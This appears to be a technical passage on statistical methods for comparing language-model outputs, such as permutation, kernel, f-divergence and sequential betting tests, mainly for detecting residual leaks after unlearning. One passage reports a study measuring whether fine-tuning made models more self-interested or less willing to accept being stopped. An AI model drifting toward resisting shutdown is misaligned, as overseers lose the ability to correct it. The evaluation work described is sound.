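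Suppose there are 20 prompts with 10 completions each per model. Both models give the targeted answer 90% of the time on half the prompts, where it is easy to guess, and 10% of the time on the rest. By chance, the difference between the two models' overall rates has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Shuffling completions across prompts produces a standard deviation of 5 points, because some reshuffled groups get more completions from the easy prompts, which can't happen in the real comparison. An observed difference of 9 points is then 1.8 standard deviations from zero instead of 3, and the test may miss it.

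Shuffling across prompts can also cause the opposite error, a false positive, if failed requests leave one model with more completions on the easy prompts. That model's overall rate is then higher even if the models are identical. Shuffling within prompts prevents this too, because each model keeps its own number of completions on every prompt.

### Swapping labels within pairs

When each model gives one completion per prompt, shuffling within prompts means swapping the two models' labels on each prompt independently with probability 1/2. For leak counts, a swap changes nothing on prompts where both models leak or neither does, so the result depends only on prompts where exactly one model leaks.

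In the running example, suppose the edited model leaks on 5 of 100 prompts and the reference leaks on one different prompt. Of the 64 possible outcomes of six coin tosses, 14 are at least as uneven as five to one, so the two-sided p-value is 14/64, or 0.22. Fisher's exact test gives almost the same value, 0.21.

Pairing helps when the models tend to leak on the same prompts. Suppose the reference leaks on 20 of 100 prompts by guessing, and the edited model leaks on those 20 and on 10 more. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.14. The paired test uses only the 10 prompts where the models differ, all leaks by the edited model, and gives 0.002. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that pairing cut the number of benchmark questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between open models.

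### Claims about new prompts

Rejecting the null hypothesis after shuffling within prompts shows that the models differ on at least some of the prompts tested. A test of whether they would differ on other prompts can give a very different result on the same data.

Suppose an evaluator samples 10 completions from each model on each of 25 prompts. The edited model leaks every time on one prompt and never on the others, and the reference never leaks, so the overall leak rates are 4% and 0%. Shuffling completions between the models within each prompt gives a one-sided p-value of 1/184,756 if the evaluator counts every possible reshuffle, which is strong evidence of a leak on that prompt. For a claim about prompts in general, the evaluator should toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' full sets of 10 completions. Only one prompt shows any difference, and half of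 the possible coin tosses leave that prompt unswapped, so the one-sided p-value is 0.5. One leaking prompt out of 25 is a serious finding if the aim was to remove the behavior completely, but it is weak evidence about how often the model would leak on new prompts.

The loss of information can be expressed as an effective sample size. Let $n$ be the total number of completions, $m$ the number per prompt and $\rho$ the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. Then

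$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 25 prompts, 10 completions on each and $\rho = 0.3$, the 250 completions are equivalent to about 68 independent ones. Taking 100 completions per prompt would raise that only to about 81. With 250 prompts and one completion on each, all 250 would be independent. For a claim about new prompts, writing more prompts is therefore much better than sampling more completions on the old ones. If both models answer the same prompts, the relevant $\rho$ is the one for the difference between their results, because the prompt difficulty they share cancels out.

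Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. Kotawala compared neighboring models on the leaderboard of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair, the correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, the denominator in the formula was 31.5, so the 12,032 questions counted as only about 380 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the subjects would have calculated that 432 questions were enough to detect the gap between these two models. Accounting for the subjects raised that number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

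Rewordings of one question form a group as well. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether fine-tuning had made models more self-interested or less willing to accept being stopped, using 30 questions for each trait and six wordings of each question. To get confidence intervals, Kaplan resampled whole questions, with all their wordings, 10,000 times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, likewise keeps repeated answers to one question together when resampling.

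Kaplan also ran a check that any evaluator can copy. He compared two samples from the same model, for 40 model configurations and three sets of questions, including one of harmful requests. The 95% interval excluded zero in 3 of the 120 comparisons, where chance would produce about 6. A much higher number would have suggested a mistake in the test.

Swapping labels by whole groups can produce a small p-value only if there are enough groups. TOFU's smallest forget set covers two authors, so a test of a claim about authors in general has only four possible swaps. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap stays the same when all the labels are swapped, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/4, however many questions each author has. With 10 authors, it is 2/1024. The test is exact if the models behave identically on every author or prompt. If they match only on average, the test is approximate and needs a reasonable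 number of groups.

### Testing language models under changes of prompt and model

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) builds a permutation test on sentence embeddings. The evaluator samples the same number of outputs before and after a change, such as a new instruction or a different model, and scores the similarity of pairs of outputs. One list of scores comes from pairs within the first sample, and the other from pairs with one output from each sample. If the change had no effect, the two lists should have similar distributions. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a measure of difference that is zero for identical distributions.

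The permutation test shuffles the outputs and then forms new lists of scores. Shuffling the scores directly would be a mistake because each output appears in many of the scored pairs, so the scores are not exchangeable.

In their first experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four non-medical roles, such as comedian and child, to change them. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 roughly fit this pattern. None of their eight tests on medical roles was significant at the 5% level, and five of the eight on non-medical roles were. For the seven smaller models, 7 of 28 tests on medical roles were significant, as were 6 of 28 on non-medical roles. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but the low number of detections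 for non-medical roles could also mean that the test had little power on those models.

The results depended heavily on the embedding model. Three of the eight roles had a significant effect with one model, and all eight did with each of three others. The permutation test controls false positives with any embedding, so the most likely explanation is that acting as a doctor changes the answers slightly and the first model's embedding was too coarse to detect it.

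In another experiment, closer to an unlearning evaluation, Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared eight models with GPT-4. The p-values on their conference poster are 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM-135M, 0.10 for GPT-2, and between 0.24 and 0.67 for the other five. They report that most models align with GPT-4. That is too generous, because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019 whose answers are plainly unlike GPT-4's, so the test must have lacked power. By comparison, the Hamming test of Gao and colleagues, with 250 outputs per model, distinguished GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, from each of five open models every time.

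### Testing many behaviors

An evaluator may want to test 20 behaviors at once. If the edited model matches the reference on all of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 64%. Three corrections are common:

- Bonferroni again sets the threshold for 20 tests at 0.0025, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.
- Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects less.
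- The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/20$, and rejects the $k$ smallest. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejections, provided the tests are independent or positively related.

Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.004 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.1. Bonferroni rejects one null hypothesis, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

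None of the eight comparisons with GPT-4 remains significant after any of these corrections. The smallest p-value is 0.02, and Bonferroni and Holm would both require it to be at most 0.00625. In the experiment with roles, 18 of 72 tests were significant, compared with about 4 expected by chance. At most two of the 18 would remain significant under Bonferroni, which requires p-values below 0.0007, because only two were below 0.001.

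With too few reshuffles, no result can be significant after correction for multiple testing. The smallest possible p-value with $B$ reshuffles is $1/(B+1)$, so reaching a threshold of 0.0025 takes at least 399. With exactly 399, a single reshuffled value at least as large as the real one prevents rejection, so several thousand are preferable. Holm's correction requires just as many reshuffles as Bonferroni's, because the smallest p-value must meet the same threshold under both.

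Leaving out the added one is most harmful when many tests are run. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics, where researchers test 30,000 genes with 1,000 reshuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 p-values will be exactly zero and remain significant after any multiple-testing correction. With 20 behaviors and 100 reshuffles each, the chance of at least one such zero is 18%.

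The evaluator can also apply each shuffle of the labels to all 20 behaviors, put the 20 resulting statistics on a common scale, and record the largest. The evaluator then compares each behavior's real statistic, on the same scale, with those maxima. Unlike Bonferroni, this accounts for behaviors that tend to occur together, and 19 reshuffles are enough in principle to reach a p-value of 0.05.

Corrections for multiple testing make residual behavior harder to detect. For 20 tests, Bonferroni raises the sample size needed for 80% power by a factor of about 1.9. A developer could therefore make an edited model more likely to pass by adding irrelevant behaviors to the list of those tested. The evaluator should settle the list before seeing any results and correct for everything on it. *evalci* corrects across all the comparisons it runs, so a user can't shrink the correction by reporting only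 some of them. Checking the same test repeatedly as outputs come in also raises the false-positive rate, and these corrections don't account for that.

An evaluator may have to test the same model in several settings. Kaplan fine-tuned a model that can reason before answering on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. The two models gave non-self-interested answers about equally often with reasoning on, but with reasoning off the model trained on harmful advice gave them 30 percentage points less often. An evaluator who tests 20 behaviors in both settings runs 40 tests, so the Bonferroni correction requires at least 799 reshuffles.

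## Power and sample cost when outputs are high-dimensional

A permutation test keeps the false positive rate at 5% with any statistic, but it doesn't give a weak statistic more power. The number of outputs an evaluator needs depends largely on how many kinds of difference the test has to cover. A few hundred are enough to compare the rates of one known behavior, but a test that had to detect every possible difference between two language models would need more outputs than anyone could generate.

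### Sample sizes for two leak rates

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the leak rates of the edited model and the reference. The number of independent outputs needed from each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level, $1-\beta$ is the power, and a standard normal variable falls below $z_q$ with probability $q$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the squared term is 7.85. For 90% power it is 10.5.

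| Edited model's leak rate | Reference's leak rate | Outputs per model | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 280 | 14 and 3 |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 2,900 | 15 and 3 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 5% | 4% | 6,700 | 340 and 270 |

The first two rows have almost the same expected numbers of leaks. When leaks are rare, power depends on how many leaks the evaluator sees, so dividing both rates by ten multiplies the sample size by about ten. The last row shows how much harder the task becomes when the reference often produces the correct answer by chance.

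The 220 outputs given in the discussion of classifiers were for a one-sided test. Fisher's exact test is conservative with small counts and needs about 330 outputs per model for the first row. All these figures assume independent outputs. With 10 completions per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the required 280 outputs increase to about 1,040.

Generating short answers is cheap. At the most expensive endpoint that Gao and colleagues audited, a test with 250 short completions cost $0.14, so 2,900 completions would cost less than $2. Checking 5,800 answers by hand for leaks, or running an agent 5,800 times on a long task, would cost far more.

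### Why no test can detect every difference

In the main experiments of Gao and colleagues, an output is one of 25 prompts followed by up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. That allows about $6 \times 10^{256}$ different outputs. If an evaluator treats each one as a separate category, almost all categories will be empty in any sample.

Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many samples such a comparison needs. Suppose there are $N$ categories, and the test must tell identical distributions from distributions at least $\varepsilon$ apart, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all categories. To be right two-thirds of the time, the test needs a number of samples proportional to

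$$\max\left\{\frac{N^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{N^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right\}.$$

They gave a test that achieves this and proved that no test can do better by more than a constant factor.

In the running example, the distance between the edited model and the reference is 0.08 if the only categories are "leak" and "no leak". For that distance, the expression is about 220 with two categories, 4,900 with a thousand, 290,000 with a million, and more than $10^{172}$ with all $6 \times 10^{256}$ outputs as separate categories. The expression omits a constant factor, so only its growth is meaningful.

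The test that Chan and colleagues propose shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose output $i$ appears $a_i$ times in the edited model's sample and $b_i$ times in the reference's. For every output that appears at least once, the test computes the following value, and the statistic is the sum of these values:

$$\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{a_i+b_i} - 1.$$

An output that appears only once contributes $1/1 - 1 = 0$. One that appears twice contributes 1 if both copies come from the same model and −1 if they come from different models. Therefore, only repeated outputs affect the statistic, and long completions rarely repeat.

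The lower bound describes the worst case, in which the difference is scattered over rare outputs with no pattern. Differences between real models have patterns. A leaked fact makes certain words more common, and Gao and colleagues expect language to put most of its probability on a few tokens at each position. An evaluator can avoid the bound by using such a pattern to choose a kernel or score that treats many different outputs as similar. The test then has low power against differences that the kernel or score does not capture.

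Under this distance, testing whether two distributions are close enough takes even more samples than testing whether they are identical. For a fixed tolerance, the required number of samples grows like $N/\log N$ instead of $N^{2/3}$. With a million categories, that is about 72,000 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. This is another reason to run equivalence tests on a leak rate rather than on whole outputs.

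### Why kernel tests lose power in high dimensions

A kernel test can use outputs that are similar but not identical, so it doesn't depend on repeats. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) identifies two mistakes that have sometimes led researchers to conclude that such tests work well in any number of dimensions.

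One mistake is to confuse estimating the MMD with testing whether it is zero. The estimation error has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the dimension, but the true MMD can shrink as the dimension grows, and a smaller MMD is harder to distinguish from zero.

The other mistake was to use examples in which each added dimension brings new evidence. If two normal distributions in $d$ dimensions differ only in their means, and the means differ by 1 in every coordinate, power barely falls as $d$ grows. Gretton and colleagues had used an example of this kind. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should hold the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant. The KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly one output indicates which distribution it came from. For these normal distributions, holding it constant means shifting the mean in only one coordinate,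 so that every added dimension is pure noise.

Under this rule, power fell with dimension in all their experiments and at every bandwidth they tried. The bandwidth sets how quickly a Gaussian kernel's similarity score falls with distance. A common choice, the median heuristic, sets it to the median distance between the sampled points. With that choice and a shift of one standard deviation, they find

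$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{1}{e\,(d+2)},$$

which is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0004 in 1,000. Much smaller bandwidths make it shrink exponentially. The median heuristic gave the most power for normal distributions but not for Laplace distributions, where larger bandwidths did better.

The required sample size is easiest to calculate for a linear kernel. If the evaluator knows which coordinate has shifted by one standard deviation, about 13 outputs per model are enough for 80% power in a one-sided test. To detect the same shift, an MMD test that weighs all coordinates equally needs about 80 outputs per model in 100 dimensions and about 710 in 10,000. This number grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

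Rare leaks are even harder to detect from the average output, because they move it only slightly. Suppose an encoder represents each output by 100 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and a leak shifts one of them by 5. A gap of four percentage points in the leak rate then moves that number's mean by only 0.2. The linear MMD test needs about 2,000 outputs per model to detect the gap, compared with 280 for counting leaks.

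High dimension also limits the kinds of difference that a kernel test can detect. According to *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), when the sample size grows more slowly than the square root of the dimension, MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. When it grows faster than that but more slowly than the 3/2 power of the dimension, MMD mainly detects differences in means, variances and covariances. For an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, those powers are about 32 and 32,000, but the theory describes growth rates, not exact cutoffs. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) reports that when the dimension is far larger than the sample size, MMD permutation tests can entirely miss a difference that lies only in how the coordinates depend on each other, with each coordinate's own distribution unchanged.

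The Hamming kernel misses the same differences at any sample size, as the "Seattle, Paris" example showed. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, so in theory it can detect any difference between distributions given enough samples, but with only a few hundred high-dimensional embeddings the test may have little power. Embeddings of real text probably vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which would make the problem milder than their dimension suggests.

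### Longer completions, and characters instead of tokens

Gao and colleagues measured how power changes with text length, using 250 completions per model and comparing only the first 1 to 50 tokens of each. Tests that treat every distinct completion as its own category gained a little power between one and five tokens, then lost most of their power as the text got longer. Tests using the Hamming and all-substrings kernels kept much more of their power.

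Commercial services usually return text without token boundaries, so Gao and colleagues compared completions character by character in their audit. Completions of 50 tokens ran to as many as 1,000 characters, and the number of possible outputs rose to about $10^{5192}$. The table shows how often the Hamming test detected each of three changes to Llama-3 8B.

| Change | Tokens, 250 outputs | Characters, 250 outputs | Characters, 1,250 outputs |
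|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 62% | 100% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 38% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 79% | 30% | 96% |

Using five times as many outputs more than made up for the loss, and Gao and colleagues estimate that an audit of this size would still cost less than $5.

They attribute the loss to the higher dimension, but a likely cause is the Hamming kernel's sensitivity to position, because words of different lengths shift all the characters after them. The number of possible outputs can't be the whole explanation, since the characters contain nearly the same information as the tokens and the best possible test would do about equally well on either. Reducing Llama-3.1 8B to 4-bit weights badly damaged the model, and the power to detect that change stayed at 100% in both representations.

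Longer outputs can also help, because a difference has more text in which to appear. In the character-level tests, power was generally highest on programming exercises, where completions ran up to 250 tokens instead of 50. The test detected the watermark on Llama-3.1 8B 85% of the time on those exercises and never on the Wikipedia passages. But the tasks differ in more than length, and on chat prompts with the same 250-token limit, the test detected the watermark only 38% of the time. The safest way to detect a leak is to generate answers long enough for the old fact to appear, then look for the fact itself so that the surrounding text doesn't dilute the signal.

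Access to the reference's probabilities can reduce the number of outputs needed. Gao and colleagues tried tests that compare how often each completion appeared with its probability under the reference model. The best of these had more power than the two-sample tests when there were fewer than about 1,000 outputs, but less when there were more. They could calculate probabilities only for completions that had appeared, and they suspect this approximation biased the tests.

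### Broad shifts and narrow ones

Ribero distinguishes broad shifts, such as one image model producing brighter pictures than another, from narrow ones, such as a model giving one peculiar output in response to a specific prompt wording. MMD is good at detecting broad shifts, including a change in tone after unlearning, but it can miss narrow ones, and a fact that survives unlearning usually produces a narrow shift.

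The reason is visible in the formulas. When the kernel sorts outputs into categories, MMD² adds up $(p_c-q_c)^2$, so a rise from 1% to 5% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 54%. The χ² divergence divides each term by the reference's probability:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_c \frac{(p_c-q_c)^2}{q_c}.$$

In the running example, the chi-squared divergence is $0.0016/0.01 + 0.0016/0.99 = 0.162$, and leaks account for 99% of it. If the leak rate rose from 50% to 54% instead, the divergence would be only 0.0064. With just two categories, this divergence and the MMD lead to the same comparison of leak rates. With many categories, random variation in the common outputs can hide a rare leak in the MMD, and dividing by $q_c$ counteracts this.

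The χ² divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. They all depend on the likelihood ratio $r(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, also called the density ratio, which is 5 for a leak in the running example. Each f-divergence averages some function of this ratio:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\big[f(r(Y))\big].$$

The function is $(t-1)^2$ for χ², $t\log t$ for the KL divergence, and $\max(t-\gamma, 0)$ for the hockey-stick divergence, which counts only ratios above a chosen limit $\gamma$.

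### How f-divergence kernel tests work

The evaluator doesn't know the density ratio, so Ribero and colleagues first estimate it from the samples with a kernel method. A regularization parameter $\lambda$ controls how smooth the estimate is. A large $\lambda$ keeps the estimate close to 1 everywhere, which suppresses noise but also flattens real peaks.

They then plug the estimated ratio $\hat r$ into a second formula for the divergence, which uses samples from both models:

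$$\hat D_f = \operatorname{avg}_{P}\big[f'(\hat r(X))\big] - \operatorname{avg}_{Q}\big[f^*(f'(\hat r(Y)))\big],$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$ and $f^*$ is its convex conjugate, a standard transform. Plugging $\hat r$ directly into the definition of $D_f$ would be simpler, but in their experiments it gave much less power.

For the hockey-stick divergence, the test flags every output whose estimated ratio is at least $\gamma$, then subtracts $\gamma$ times the share flagged in the reference's sample from the share flagged in the edited model's sample. In the running example, with $\gamma = 2$ and a perfect estimate, it flags exactly the leaks, and the result is $0.05 - 2 \times 0.01 = 0.03$. With $\gamma = 5$, the result is zero. If $\gamma = e^{\varepsilon}$, the divergence is zero in both directions exactly when the definition of unlearning holds with that $\varepsilon$ and $\delta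 = 0$, so the test can allow for a difference the evaluator has agreed to tolerate.

Finally, a permutation test turns the estimate into a p-value. The test repeats the whole calculation after every shuffle, for 30 settings (five kernel bandwidths and six values of $\lambda$) and in both directions, because $D_f(P\,\|\,Q)$ and $D_f(Q\,\|\,P)$ can differ. Estimating the ratio takes time proportional to the cube of the sample size, so the test is much slower than an ordinary MMD test.

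### Results on two synthetic benchmarks

Ribero and colleagues compared the tests on data where they could control the difference between the two distributions. One benchmark adds smooth waves to a uniform distribution in one or two dimensions. With 500 samples from each distribution, MMD had the most power, as theory predicts for smooth differences, but several f-divergence tests had nearly as much. All the tests did worse in two dimensions than in one.

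The other benchmark, Expo-1D, comes from particle physics and is much more like a search for a leak. The reference is a spectrum of about 2,000 events that become exponentially rarer at higher energies. The alternative adds a narrow bump of up to 100 events at an energy where the reference has very few. The largest bump makes up 4.8% of all events, in an energy range that holds about 0.1% of the reference events.

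With 1,000 samples from each distribution, MMD had low power against small bumps. DrMMD, a regularized χ² test, was the best test based on a single divergence at every bump size, and its power reached 96%. KALE, a regularized KL test, also did well on small bumps, but its power leveled off at around 40 events.

An evaluator who knew which range to check wouldn't need any of these tests. A bump of 20 events would put about 11 of 1,000 samples in that range, versus 1 from the reference, and comparing those counts would give a p-value of about 0.006.

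A second set of trials used 5,000 samples from each distribution, a significance level of 2.3% and bumps of different positions and widths.

| Energy at the bump's center | Width (standard deviation) | Share of events in the bump | MMD | DrMMD | KALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.16 | 4.3% | 62% | 11% | 32% |
| 4.0 | 0.01 | 0.3% | 3% | 22% | 33% |
| 4.0 | 0.16 | 0.9% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| 4.0 | 0.64 | 0.6% | 3% | 4% | 47% |
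| 6.4 | 0.16 | 0.5% | 4% | 32% | 54% |

MMD did best on the largest bump, which lay in a crowded part of the spectrum. It detected the four smaller bumps barely more often than its false positive rate. Each figure comes from 100 trials and could be off by about 10 percentage points, but the difference between MMD and KALE is much larger.

The ranking of the tests may not carry over to language models, whose outputs have far more dimensions. Estimating a density ratio is much easier with one number per sample than with a 1,000-dimensional embedding. Even with ten dimensions, KALE rarely rejected equality in the unlearning experiment, while MMD and DrMMD always did.

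### Choosing a kernel without wasting outputs

The median heuristic needs no tuning, but it can fail when the largest variation in the data is unrelated to the difference between the models. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) illustrates this with an artificial dataset called Blobs, in which the points form separate clusters and the two distributions differ only within them. A bandwidth based on the distances between clusters obscures this difference. The same problem could arise with answers about 20 different people if an encoder separated the answers mainly by person.

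An evaluator could instead set some outputs aside, try many kernels on them, and keep the one that best separates the two models. When outputs are scarce, this greatly reduces the power of the test. In the running example, setting aside half of the 280 outputs per model would cut the power of a direct comparison of leak rates from 80% to about 50%. *Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) points out that the chosen kernel may also fit noise if too few outputs are used to select it.

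Aggregation uses all the outputs for every kernel. In MMD-FUSE, which *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) describes, the combined statistic for $K$ equally weighted kernels is

$$\mathrm{FUSE} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_k}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a different parameter from the one that smooths the density ratio. If it is small, the result is close to the average of the kernels' values, and if it is large, close to the maximum. For three kernels with values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.010 and $\lambda = 500$, the result is 0.0079, so the test can detect a difference even if only one kernel is good at picking it up. If the test used the maximum instead, adding any kernel could raise the statistic, even one that was useless for the comparison. The permutation test recomputes the combined value after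 each shuffle, so the false positive rate stays correct.

When values are on very different scales, the largest can still dominate. MMDAgg avoids this by testing each kernel separately at a stricter level, which it sets using extra permutations. It rejects equality if any of these tests does. For 30 settings, a Bonferroni correction would roughly double the sample size needed to compare leak rates. MMDAgg can use a milder correction because neighboring bandwidths usually give similar results.

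Ribero and colleagues use the FUSE formula to combine the settings for each divergence, and the MMDAgg method to combine the divergences into one test, f-Agg. It came second to MMD on the smooth benchmark. f-Agg is a good choice for an evaluator who doesn't know what kind of difference to expect.

Resampling mainly adds computing time. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) ran MMD-FUSE with 1,999 permutations and MMDAgg with two separate sets of 1,999 resamples. When a model's outputs take a lot of computing time to generate, this resampling takes much less time than generating twice as many outputs.

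### Reducing each output to a behavior score

An evaluator who knows which behavior to look for can reduce the dimension most effectively by giving each output a single score. This amounts to using a kernel with one feature, such as whether the output leaks or, in an example from Gao and colleagues, whether an answer passes an automatic check.

*API-TAIL* (2026) shows how much a suitable score can help even when the content of the unusual outputs isn't known in advance. Its test is designed to catch companies that answer a small share of requests with a cheaper model. For each response, the test adds up how surprising the tokens are under the advertised model, subtracts the total expected from that model, and divides by the standard deviation. It adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores average about zero, then counts the responses that score above 3. The adjustment keeps an honest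 difference in sampling settings, which shifts all the scores together, from looking like a substitution.

The researchers substituted another model's answers in 10% of 200 requests. The method detected the main substitutes 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% of the time in four settings, and it falsely flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers also ran adapted versions of the Hamming test and of Zhu and colleagues' rank test in two settings, and neither ever detected the main substitutes.

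That comparison is harsher than an unlearning evaluation would be, since every test had to tolerate 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the honest model. An evaluator who runs both models with identical settings can use a lower threshold. Still, the result fits the theory, since a few odd responses barely change an average over the whole sample but stand out in a count of extreme scores.

A score can also miss changes it was not designed to detect. One substitute, an earlier release of the same model running on its developer's own platform, wrote longer answers that hardly ever looked unusual. When it answered 10% of requests, the method never detected it. In an unlearning evaluation, the same score, computed under the reference model, would flag both leaked facts and garbled text, so someone would have to read the flagged outputs to tell them apart.

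Scoring errors raise the required sample size. In the running example, the test needs 280 outputs per model if the grader recognizes leaks perfectly. It needs about 360 if the grader misses one leak in five, about 480 if the grader catches every leak but wrongly flags 2% of clean answers, and about 670 if the grader has both faults. False flags increase the sample size more because clean answers vastly outnumber leaks, so it is worth having a person check every flagged answer without knowing which model wrote it.

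### Planting a known leak

The formula for two leak rates doesn't apply to an MMD test or a trained classifier. Their power depends on the kernel, the prompts and how the models write, so the evaluator has to measure it. Reddi and colleagues describe the general method, which is to draw samples from two distributions known to differ, run the test, and repeat many times. The share of runs in which the test rejects estimates the power.

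For residual behavior, the original model is a convenient source of leaks:

1. Collect a large pool of outputs from the reference and from the original model on the target prompts.
2. Draw two samples of the planned size from the reference's pool, without using any output twice.
3. In one sample, replace each output with probability $w$ by the original model's output on the same prompt.
4. Run the complete test, including any choice of kernel and all the permutations.
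5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times and record the share of rejections.

In the running example, $w = 4.5\%$ produces the edited model's leak rate of 5%. The evaluator should also run the procedure with $w = 0$, where the share of rejections is the false positive rate. The standard error of an estimated power of 80% is 4 percentage points with 100 repetitions and 1.3 with 1,000. None of this requires the edited model, so the evaluator can choose the test and the sample size before seeing any of that model's outputs.

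It helps to vary $w$. Zhu and colleagues measured power at substitution rates from 0 to 100% and summarized the results by the area under the curve. This area is a poor measure of how well a test detects rare leaks. A test that never detected leak rates below 10% and always detected higher ones would score 0.9 out of 1, yet miss the leak in the running example every time. A more useful summary is the smallest leak rate that the test detects with 80% power at the planned sample size. If the evaluator counts leaks in 100 outputs per model and the reference leaks 1% of the time, that rate is about 10%.

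The measured power depends on which leaks the evaluator plants. The original model may state the old fact plainly, whereas an edited model may paraphrase it or reveal it only under an unusual prompt. The evaluator should therefore also plant reworded leaks, and try concentrating the same number of leaks on a few prompts. Real edits usually change the style of the output too, while planting a leak leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A test on whole outputs may reject equality because of style alone, so the measured power applies to detecting the leak only if the test's score responds to the leak and little else.

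## Sequential tests that stop when the evidence suffices

The sample-size formula for two leak rates requires a guess at the rates. An evaluator who plans for 5% and 1% will generate 280 outputs per model, even if the edited model leaks 30% of the time and the first 30 outputs make that obvious. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once they are clear would require fewer outputs. Doing this with an ordinary test raises the false positive rate, but sequential tests are designed to keep it under control.

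### Why repeated checks cause false positives

If two models are identical, a p-value computed at one fixed sample size falls below 0.05 in 5% of evaluations. The p-value fluctuates as more outputs arrive, so it falls below 0.05 at some point in more than 5% of evaluations. An evaluator who stops the first time this happens reports a false positive in all of them. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the resulting false positive rates for tests at the 5% level. The rate is 14% with five equally spaced checks, 19% with ten and 37% with 100, and it reaches 100% with unlimited checks.

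Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence limit also inflates the error rate. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated an evaluator who recomputes a 95% upper limit after every five samples and approves a model update once the limit falls below 2%. This evaluator wrongly approved 33% of updates whose true rate was exactly 2%.

One remedy is to plan a few checks and use a stricter threshold at each, about 0.016 for five checks. Testing by betting lets the evaluator check after every output, without setting an end point in advance.

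### Testing by betting

The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in every round. Each bet must be fixed before the round's outputs arrive, and it must not increase wealth on average if the null is true. Wealth can never fall below zero. The test rejects the null when wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level.

A wealth $W_t$ of this kind is called an e-process: under the null, its average is at most 1 whatever rule the evaluator uses to decide when to stop. Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to a 1939 work by Jean Ville, then limits false positives over the whole course of the test:

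$$\Pr\left(W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose the evaluator stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. If this happened in more than one in 20 evaluations of identical models, average wealth at stopping would be above 1, which is impossible when the bets are fair.

In the running example, let both models answer the same prompt in each round. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the edited model leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y_t$ be the same for the reference. A simple bet that the edited model leaks more is

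$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \lambda\,(x_t - y_t)\big],$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 0.5$, wealth rises by half when only the edited model leaks, halves when only the reference leaks, and otherwise stays the same. Here is a plausible run, in batches of 50 prompts.

| Batch | Only the edited model leaks | Only the reference leaks | Batch multiplies wealth by | Wealth |
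|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3.375 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 8.54 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 6.41 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3.375 | 21.6 |

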